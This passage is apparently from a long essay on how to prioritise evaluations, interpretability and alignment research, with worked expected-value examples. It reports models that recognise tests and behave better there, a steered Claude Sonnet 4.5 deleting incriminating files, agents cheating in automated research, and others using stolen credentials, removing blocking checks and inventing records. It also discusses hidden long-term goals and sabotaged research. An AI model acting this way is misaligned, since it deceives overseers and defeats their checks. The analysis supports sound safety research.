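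It can also take a long time to learn that an approach isn't working. Leike says his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. They don't really know why. Their best guess is that the tasks they had labels for didn't benefit from the model's reasoning, in which case they learned little about tasks that do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he points out that people can still read and check what current models do. Models that misbehave have usually stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning, and testers can provoke the misbehaviour with invented scenarios. A more capable model could hide its intentions better.

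Hubinger worries most about training models to achieve goals over long periods, such as running a business for profit. Such training rewards a model for gaining resources and influence. A model that developed its own long-term goals this way would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep its developers from changing those goals. At the beginning of 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20–25%, compared with 5–10% for the initial training on text. He has since lowered the second estimate to 1–5%. But companies had done little long-term training when he wrote, so the good news about current models mostly concerned the danger that had worried him least.

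### Do researchers drift towards easier problems?

Weak feedback can also affect which problems people choose. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most of the field works on problems where progress is easier rather than on the ones that need to be solved.

He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and produces some small but tangible results. Funders keep paying Bob because they can see his results, though they can't easily tell whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely. If this happens often enough, most of the remaining researchers will be working on problems that produce results quickly.

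Wentworth adds that individuals tend to avoid the hardest part of a problem as soon as they notice it. Someone studying the camera example might wonder how to manage without trustworthy sensors, see no way to begin, and go back to a version where the sensors work. They can then tell themselves that partial progress is still useful, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. He also thinks company executives who want to build advanced AI quickly will prefer safety experts whose views allow it.

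His solution is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. If he is right, such a person may add a great deal to theoretical work, while another typical graduate adds little.

The story of Alice and Bob explains how a field could neglect its hardest problems, but it doesn't show that Bob's work is useless. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, but largely assumes they aren't. Alice might have failed because she lacked the necessary skill, or because the problem is so hard that even a brilliant newcomer would achieve nothing.

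One reply compares alignment with the history of language models. Some experts in older methods insisted that neural networks were learning only surface patterns, not real meaning, but work that looked superficial to them led to much more capable systems. Progress on today's alignment problems may accumulate in the same way. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, is optimistic because he expects AI progress to be gradual enough that no new model suddenly gains a decisive advantage, so people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

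In a 2025 essay on the prospects for automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test ideas about deception and oversight that were once mostly speculation. He therefore expects a great deal from experiments, but he thinks that safely building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will also require some conceptual advances.

A possible compromise is to build small versions of the hard problems. Researchers can plant a fault in a model, as they do when testing interpretability tools, and check whether a repair removes it. They call such models "model organisms", after the species biologists study, such as fruit flies. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a list of research it wanted to fund, compares these tests to medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. Hubinger wants researchers to apply this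 approach next to the long-term training that worries him.

This answers part of Wentworth's criticism, because it gives researchers feedback on a problem they otherwise couldn't test. But a planted fault may be easier to find or remove than one that arises naturally. One reason to think so is that the interpretability tools found planted secrets but couldn't explain ordinary mistakes.

### How the ranking changes with the difficulty

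Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguished optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for alignment. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah has compared the possible levels of difficulty to building a steam engine, landing on the moon, and settling P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks the moon landing is still a plausible comparison. The choice between evaluations, interpretability and alignment research depends heavily on which comparison is closest.

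If alignment is easy, existing methods and ordinary improvements to them will be enough. Leike reports that, in Anthropic's automated audits, each new generation of its models in 2025 was considerably better aligned, and that OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. According to Transformer, in January 2026 David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Garriga-Alonso had left his safety job a month earlier because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research.

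If alignment is easy, another alignment researcher adds little, because companies already want well-behaved products and the main remaining dangers are misuse and carelessness. Leike points out that if simple training can make a model behave well, it can also produce a malicious version. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities and outside checks that companies have applied the known methods therefore become more valuable. Probes that detect misuse with little computation remain useful, but a complete explanation of neural networks becomes less urgent.

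The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the most optimistic version of this view. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), written a few months before them, warned that alignment was improving as models became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

Alignment might instead be hard but solvable by trying methods, finding where they fail and trying again. This favours scalable oversight and model organisms, because existing methods would eventually fail and each earlier improvement leaves more time for the next. It also favours interpretability that shows whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. Hubinger argues that a more capable model will be better at acting well during a test, but won't necessarily be better at not thinking about the test. Evaluations that help researchers improve a method also become more valuable, much more so than another copy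 of a standard capability test.

The third possibility is that nobody can solve alignment before dangerous systems arrive. A better training method might then only make an unsafe system look more acceptable. The most valuable work would help people recognise this and delay dangerous systems. An evaluation could help by giving strong evidence of danger, or an experiment could show a promising method failing. Carlsmith thinks alignment research could still matter here by producing such evidence. But if companies and governments ignored the evidence, evaluations would not add much either.

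The time available for alignment research can also change. Theoretical work that needs 20 years is almost worthless if dangerous systems arrive in three, but it could become one of the best investments if an international agreement delays them for decades. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that with enough political will for international coordination and safety spending, the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%.

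The values below, including each project's chance of success and replacement share, are invented. They show how someone unsure how hard alignment is can still compare projects.

| Project | Alignment is easy | Hard but solvable by iteration | Unsolvable in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Interpretability tool for finding hidden aims | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
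| Method for supervising stronger systems | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Two people could agree on what each project would be worth in each of the three cases and still rank the projects differently because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Suppose someone assigns 40% to "easy", 40% to "solvable by iteration" and 20% to "unsolvable in time". The supervision method then has an expected value of 0.35, the evaluation 0.34 and the interpretability tool 0.28. If they move 20 percentage points from "easy" to "solvable by iteration", the supervision method rises to 0.50 and the interpretability tool to 0.36. If they move 20 points the other way, both fall to 0.20. The evaluation stays at 0.34 either way. With "unsolvable in time" fixed at 20%, the supervision method ranks first only if "solvable by iteration" is at least about 39% likely.

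### What automated researchers can do

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves, which changes how much another person adds. The most detailed test of this, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to well-characterised failures.

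They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, harmful answers to disguised requests, and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and could work for up to 48 hours.

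The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, for example, scored 0.5 because it closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on even one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is some evidence that alignment methods transfer to larger models, but people could still understand and grade what all of those models did. Methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

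For comparison, the team recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and that the human researchers closed 20%.

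Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents could repeatedly see their results and revise their ideas, but the human researchers could not. The best automated score also came from roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, so the agents needed only a small success to win. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea. The participants also may not have been as strong as researchers at leading AI companies.

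More direct evidence of what people add comes from 30 new runs that the team started from the human ideas and compared with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. The agents in both groups had already read a survey of earlier research, so they still depended on human work, but not on a new suggestion from an experienced person.

The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But the audit covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for it, so the small difference doesn't mean the two models were almost equally safe.

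### What an extra person can still add

Agents are very cheap for problems like these. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding computing power for training, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. Once a company uses agents this way, the replacement share of another person who proposes training methods for known, measurable faults will probably be close to 1. The team suggests that people choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine the best ones.

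Carlsmith distinguishes research by how people can check it. The easiest work to automate improves a number, as in this experiment. Ordinary experimental science is harder, because people must also decide whether an experiment was useful and what it means. For conceptual work, people can often only think and argue. He is hopeful about automating experimental alignment research, which could then help people find better ways to check conceptual work. But he describes several ways for the plan to fail:

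- An AI system may cheat or tell people what they want to hear, or people may not know what to make of its results. An extra researcher could develop better checks or look for errors that existing checks miss.
- The system may secretly pursue its own aims by sabotaging the research or withholding its best work. Researchers can look for signs of this and design procedures that make sabotage difficult.
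- There may be too few good examples of alignment research to learn from, or too little effort to adapt AI systems to it. Experienced researchers can produce the examples and build the necessary software.
- A capable and trustworthy system may arrive too late, or companies may not give it enough computing power, money or staff. More technical work helps only partly here, since someone also has to secure the time and resources.

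Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of the experiment's 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much of the monitoring as well as the research, so the monitor may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

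Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could mislead people even if no AI system intends to. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of overlooking a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is one in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that they share an assumption that hides the danger, the chance that all five overlook it is at least 5%. Another 500 studies with the same assumption wouldn't reduce that chance, so one person who tests the assumption could add more than all of them.

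Leike is more optimistic. He argues that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment is their own field, and that they can find ways to measure progress in many areas. His team also spent only a small part of its time on decisions that depend on research judgement. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The assistants were clearly valuable by then, but the managers still wanted to keep most of their staff.

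Automation could even make an extra person more valuable for a while. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week on programming and one on choosing questions and interpreting results. If agents take over the programming, that researcher can direct up to five times as many projects. The gain will be smaller if the best questions run out or experiments become slow. Chen and colleagues note that the most serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Running 48 experiments in sequence takes one day if each lasts 30 minutes, but more than three months if each lasts two days. People who can predict which experiments are worth running would then save much more time.

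Hubinger supports automating alignment research but doesn't want people to put off the hard problems until agents can solve them. The transition will probably be gradual, so people will still have much of the work to do when those problems arrive. People may have to solve some of the problems to make an automated researcher trustworthy, and they will struggle to judge its work on a problem they have never studied. If companies are racing each other by then, there may also be too little time to start.

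## How does the value of each kind of work depend on the others?

What one researcher adds often depends on what others have achieved, but the formula for comparing projects treats them as independent. For example, tests that find faults and methods for repairing those faults make each other more valuable. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable.

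### Detection and repair

Suppose an AI model has many faults. Researchers detect a share d of them and can repair a share f of those they detect. If they can't repair a fault without detecting it first:

**share of faults removed = d × f**

| d | f | Share removed | Gain from raising d by 0.1 | Gain from raising f by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
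| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the first row, researchers detect most faults but can repair few of them, so better repair adds three times as much as better detection. The second row reverses the starting values, so better detection adds more. In both rows, improving the scarcer input adds more. In the third row, other people have raised f from 0.2 to 0.6, so the same improvement in a test removes three times as many faults as in the first row.

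In the first row, improving repair is the better investment only if raising f by 0.1 costs less than three times as much as raising d by 0.1.

Projects that do the same job are usually substitutes, even if one is an evaluation and the other is interpretability research. Suppose a test detects 60% of faults and a probe detects half of those the test misses. The probe then raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points. If the test improves to 90% and the probe still detects half of what it misses, the probe adds only 5 points.

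Alignment research can complement evaluations or substitute for them. Some training methods prevent faults that nobody has detected. If such a method prevents 40% of all faults, d × f applies only to the other 60%, and raising f by 0.1 in the first row adds 3.6 percentage points instead of 6.

The formula also assumes that researchers know roughly what d is. They may not know if the model behaves differently during tests.

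### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

In September 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, reports no misaligned actions. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, the model wrote that it seemed to be facing a test. It might have behaved well because it recognised the test, so it might not behave as well in real use.

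Outside testers had the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. When asked directly whether a situation was a test, the model did no better than its predecessors, so it had apparently become more likely to raise the possibility but no better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research measured very little deception, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested.

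Because a model can recognise a test without saying so, Anthropic could not solve the problem by discarding every response that mentioned a test. Its researchers therefore compared the activations of an early version of the model with those of the final one. They found that features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity on these tests had grown most.

They then chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They ran the tests again while pushing the model's activations opposite to these directions.

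Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. Most of the others gave rates of 1–5% or zero. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files that it had originally refused to touch. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was not enough on its own to cause the misbehaviour.

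Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misaligned normally | Misaligned with recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging a rival's research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | No figure given |

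Recognising the test could explain up to three quarters of the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4 in the first set, but only a small part of it in the sabotage scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, gives another reason to think that much of the improvement was real. The model also did better in situations identical to ones that could arise in ordinary use, where nothing could reveal that it was being tested.

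*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the case as one in which the tests broke and interpretability researchers fixed them, revealing a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. That figure is the highest result from 14 directions, so it is closer to a worst case for these scenarios than to the model's true rate. With only 100 scenarios, it is also consistent with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%. The figure could be too high if suppressing the model's recognition of tests also damaged its reasoning, or too low if some recognition remained.

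The DeepMind team also describes the model as choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic found no evidence that the model wanted to fool the testers, and suspects that recognising a test just reminds the model of its ethical principles. When recognition was weaker, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing aims of its own. That is less sinister than scheming, but the tests would still make the model look safer than it is.

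The experiment needed both kinds of work, because the interpretability researchers would have had no behaviour to measure without the scenarios, and nobody could have estimated how much the recognition mattered without access to the activations.

### Awareness in later models

Anthropic's next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised some of the same tests so often that the company did not publish the full results. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the test suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios, and that it expected the model to recognise them even when it didn't say so. Anthropic could no longer rely on a test it had used to compare earlier models.

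The problem has since become more common. *EvalDetectBench* measured how well 12 models could tell whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

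Evaluation awareness is difficult to measure. In EvalDetectBench, the judges' answers depended partly on which company's model had written the transcript, and conversations written by Claude seemed more like real use to every judge. EvalDetectBench corrects for this and comes with software that can measure how recognisable an evaluation is, provided the evaluation works with Inspect. The software complements other people's evaluations by making them easier to improve.

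A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one sentence that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a low cheating rate in such environments can overstate how honest a model is elsewhere.

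Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they detected the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because a warning then looked like an attack. Hsu and Arnesen note that they could only roughly match tests to real cases.

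Evaluators therefore can't simply subtract a fixed amount from every good score. They can use steering to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, or make tests that look like real use. These approaches are partly substitutes, since a model would rarely recognize a sufficiently realistic test. The DeepMind team thinks such tests are very difficult to make, at least in the long run, and that steering has complementary strengths. The team is sure there are better methods than steering but doesn't yet know what they are.

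*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, gives some reason for optimism about realistic tests. In its simulations of real use, models suspected they were being tested about as often as they did in production, which was not true of traditional evaluations. For eight of 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new frequency better than the previous production rate did.

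But OpenAI warns that a model can still notice inconsistencies in a tool's simulated replies, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even good tests will need regular replacement, so people who can make realistic ones may stay useful longer than any one test.

### What a test result assumes

Most evaluations are black-box tests, which record only a model's inputs and outputs. Two deliberately unrealistic examples show why interpreting the results requires some theory.

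Suppose a model does well on a test of knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. It could in principle be a look-up table that contains only the answers to the test questions. It would get the same score as a dangerous model but couldn't answer any other question.

A model that does badly on the test could contain a mechanism that detects the test questions and sends them to a harmless component, while a dangerous component handles everything else. It would then get the same score as a model with no dangerous knowledge.

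Nobody thinks current models work in either of these ways. But people rule out such possibilities using often unstated beliefs about how models learn and generalise. Two people with different beliefs can draw opposite conclusions about safety from the same test result, so more results won't necessarily settle their disagreement.

Better testing can, without much theory, rule out the possibility that a model is just looking up stored answers. If evaluators write 200 new questions after the model is finished and it answers most of them, it can't have stored the answers. Similarly, a model that completes a difficult, unpublished hacking task has at least the skills that task requires.

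Good results are harder to generalise, though random sampling helps with ordinary use. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, evaluators can be about 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour in such conversations is below 0.3%. They still have to assume that the model can't tell the sample from real use and that future use will resemble the sampled conversations.

Sampling doesn't help much with rare dangers. Suppose a model would abuse its access in one conversation in a million. A sample of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 0.1% chance of including such a case, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 a day. A model might also misbehave only when it gets an opportunity that no previous model has had, and then there are no past conversations to sample.

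The two examples therefore don't show that evaluations are useless. Similar doubts apply to any attempt to predict the future from experiments, and they matter most for rare or unprecedented dangers and for models that recognise tests. The second example is less far-fetched than it sounds, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a mild version of it.

Looking inside a model also requires assumptions. Anthropic had to assume that its 14 directions were related to recognising tests, and it used the random features to check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that what a model represents about being tested can differ from what it says, and that steering has effects of its own. In Olmo, a family of open models, the representation already existed after the initial training, grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same, but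 the effects of steering kept growing with each stage of training. A steering method checked on one version of a model may therefore behave differently on the next.

Theoretical alignment researchers can make evaluations more useful by working out when a model would have a reason to behave differently in tests, then telling evaluators which assumptions to check and which situations to include.

### Testing the repairs

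OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* (2026), "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it". A weak test makes it hard both to find faults and to choose between fixes.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 test scenarios, and new training reduces this to 10. The training may have repaired 90 faults, or it may have repaired 40 and taught the model to recognise the other 50 scenarios as tests. The score is the same either way, but on an equally difficult set of scenarios that the model doesn't recognise as tests, it would misbehave in about 10 in the first case and about 60 in the second. Without such a set, a company might choose a training method that mostly hides faults over one that repairs more of them.

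Researchers ran into a version of this problem when they tested whether deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules, could prevent scheming (covered in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, 2025). Part of the measured improvement seems to have come from the models' awareness of the tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluations that rely on behaviour. EvalDetectBench cites evidence that reasoning of this kind emerged in OpenAI's o3 from training meant only to make the model more capable.

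Interpretability methods need tests for the same reason. When steering changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to find out whether they suppressed its recognition of tests or merely caused a side effect. One way is to use model organisms, which are models with faults that researchers planted. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that built several such models, which act differently in evaluations. As with other planted faults, a method's success on these models is weaker evidence that it will work on behaviour that arose naturally.

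### What this means for a portfolio

MATS says it supports a "diverse portfolio" of research because the future is uncertain and different kinds of research might be useful in different possible futures. A critic objected that AI companies plan to use AI systems for alignment research, which would make most of this work obsolete. The critic would keep some of it in case that plan fails, but would put more effort into training people to find flaws in research than to produce it. MATS replied that finding flaws and producing research are hard to separate as skills. It also pointed out that research areas can help each other, for example when interpretability improves audits that look inside a model.

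The detection and repair formula supports this last point. Suppose d and f both start at 0.2, and a funder can pay for six improvements of 0.1 each. If all six go to detection, researchers remove 0.8 × 0.2, or 16% of faults. If three go to detection and three to repair, they remove 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Uncertainty by itself is a weaker reason to diversify. An investor spreads money between companies partly to avoid a large loss, but a funder who wants the greatest expected reduction in risk gains nothing from variety itself. Variety helps when returns diminish. In the earlier example with three levels of alignment difficulty, the supervision method had an expected value of 0.35 and the evaluation 0.34. If a second supervision project is worth 10% less than the first, its value is about 0.32, so the funder should pay for the evaluation next. If the evaluation were worth only 0.10, the funder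 could pay for many supervision projects before the evaluation became the better choice.

The portfolio argument can also justify almost any project, because nearly all of them would be useful in some possible future. A project worth 1 in a future with a 2% chance, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of only 0.02. Anyone who defends a project this way should say which future it would be useful in and how likely that future is.

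A field can be diverse even if each person does only one kind of work. If d is 0.6 and f is 0.2, the field needs both kinds, but the next person should work on repair if the costs are similar. One person's work won't change d or f enough to reverse that ranking, but a large enough funder could. If the costs are equal, the funder should pay for repair until f equals d, then divide its money between the two kinds of work.

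A fault that an outside evaluator finds has no effect on d × f if the report never reaches anyone who can change the training. OpenAI's new programme may help because, according to ITPro, assessors can get access to training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible for them.

Detection is probably scarcer than repair for faults that people can already measure well. AI agents can now find repairs for many of these cheaply, whereas Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of its models' real break-ins. OpenAI has recently had some success giving AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records, and researchers can now try to repair each of these faults. It is harder to say which input is scarcer for an aim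 that a model developed by itself and hides, because nobody has reliable estimates of d or f. Researchers may first have to build tests that can show whether a repair has worked.

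## Can safety work do harm, and does the risk differ between the three?

Most of the worked examples so far have set h, the harm from side effects, to zero. Real projects can speed up the development of dangerous AI systems, make people feel safer than they are, prevent small accidents that would have prompted a useful response, or cause accidents themselves. Evaluations, interpretability and alignment research differ in how much of each risk they carry, roughly as follows:

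| Possible harm | Evaluations | Interpretability | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI development | Moderate, mainly from general capability tests | Low so far | High for methods that make products more useful |
| False reassurance | High when a weak test replaces other precautions | Moderate, because few decisions depend on it yet | High when training hides a fault |
| Suppressed warnings | Low, since tests usually produce warnings | Low, except for monitoring | Highest for repairs to current models |
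| Accidents during the work | Highest for hacking tests | Low | Moderate when agents or deliberately faulty models can reach real systems |

### Speeding up AI development

Safety work has a capabilities externality if it makes AI systems more capable or speeds up their development. An evaluation can do this by revealing commercial uses for a model, which attracts investment, or by giving developers a score to improve.

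Many people who worried about an AI takeover thought that measuring what language models can do might do more harm than good. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center started the evaluation group now called METR, argued in 2023 that the group should publish more anyway. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* defended releasing test tasks, results, detailed observations of AI agents and even some information about how to build better agents.

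Christiano's main reason was that misjudging what AI can do is dangerous. A company that underestimates its model may protect it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also react mainly to what AI systems can visibly do. The people pushing progress fastest already know the models well, so published results mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration.

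Christiano also doubted that acceleration was as harmful as it seemed. If researchers neglect an easy way to improve agents, someone will probably find it later, when the underlying models are stronger and a sudden jump is more dangerous. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would be gone. He valued a day of delay later at about twice a day now, since researchers would have more powerful systems to study. The two effects then cancel out (0.5 × 2 = 1). If the later slowdown were only a quarter of a day, the harm would be twice the benefit. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days, so the net effect could be harmful or beneficial.

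Parts of Christiano's argument have held up poorly. He thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, but in June 2026 METR reported its highest cheating rate so far, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He also expected early investment to gain back the most time in neglected areas, and companies no longer neglect agents. Neither change weakens his case for informing the public. However, he expected published capabilities to have a major influence on policy unless a serious accident happened first, and a serious accident happened in 2026.

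Christiano's ratio can be applied to the evaluation tool in the first example. The tool had an expected benefit of 0.8 before replacement, so the harm from acceleration would be 0.08 to 0.16. With a replacement share of 0.4, subtracting that harm lowers the tool's value from 0.48 to between 0.32 and 0.40, still above the interpretability project's 0.30. With a replacement share of 0.9, the tool was worth only 0.08, so the same harm would cancel its value or make it harmful overall.

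But if others would have produced 90% of the tool's benefit anyway, they would probably have caused most of the acceleration too. If we count only a tenth of the harm from acceleration, the tool's value is about 0.07. In an example from Christiano, several people independently discovered how to make GPT-3 reason step by step within two months of its release, so none of them can have sped up AI much by publishing the trick.

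### How safety researchers judged the trade-off

Christiano wrote that he would become more sceptical if most people in a relevant community disagreed with him. In September 2023, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy applied a similar test to its plan to fund better measurements of what AI agents could do in the real world. The officer expected the plan to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. To find out whether most informed people would prefer to stop it, the officer surveyed 47 experienced people who worked full-time on existential risk from AI.

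The main question was whether the programme would be positive or negative overall, "ignoring opportunity cost". Of the 30 respondents, 11 answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", four "no idea" and one "lean negative". Their first instincts were more divided, and 11 felt torn.

The result is good evidence that these respondents expected more benefit than harm. It is much weaker evidence about marginal value, because they were asked to ignore what else the money and time could achieve. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered "positive" but thought there was about a 50% chance that the officer had something better to do. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and a critic pointed out that the person running it had a lot of influence over funding in the field.

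Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "no idea". He saw a good chance that evaluations would give a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. He thought even accurate tests might not help, because he knew of no workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities. He preferred hard limits on AI capabilities and work on alternative ways to build AI.

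Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, leaned positive, but his support depended on what the money would pay for. He thought spending $5 million to train an advanced model in many game environments would be bad, but fine-tuning runs costing less than $1 million were probably good. An evaluation project can therefore become capabilities research if the test requires building a better agent.

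Nobody asked the respondents to compare evaluations with interpretability. Habryka volunteered that he was less sure whether generic interpretability research was cost-effective or even beneficial overall, though he still guessed that it was. Another respondent, Jonathan Uesato, was more confident about tests for dangerous capabilities than about general capability tests, because they focus more on safety and do less to advance AI overall. For a new project, the difference between these two kinds of test matters more than Habryka's single comparison between fields.

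### Can interpretability and alignment research make AI more capable?

The main worry about interpretability is that companies could use it to build better models. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, 2024) compares interpretability with the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one in a Soviet city. The author, plex, suspects that interpretability also attracts support partly because of a second use, since companies can use it to find where their models are inefficient.

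*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* gives the example of Hyena, a less compute-intensive alternative to the attention mechanism in language models, which its developers evaluated partly with tests drawn from interpretability. plex advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, because almost anyone can imagine how their own work might do good.

Readers of *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* disputed both halves of the comparison. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and much of the rest had little use in nuclear war. Another knew of no major advance in capabilities that had depended on interpretability, and doubted that Hyena was an example. A third replied that Chris Olah's work had changed how many researchers think about neural networks, much as a good textbook would, though this kind of influence, while real, is almost impossible to measure.

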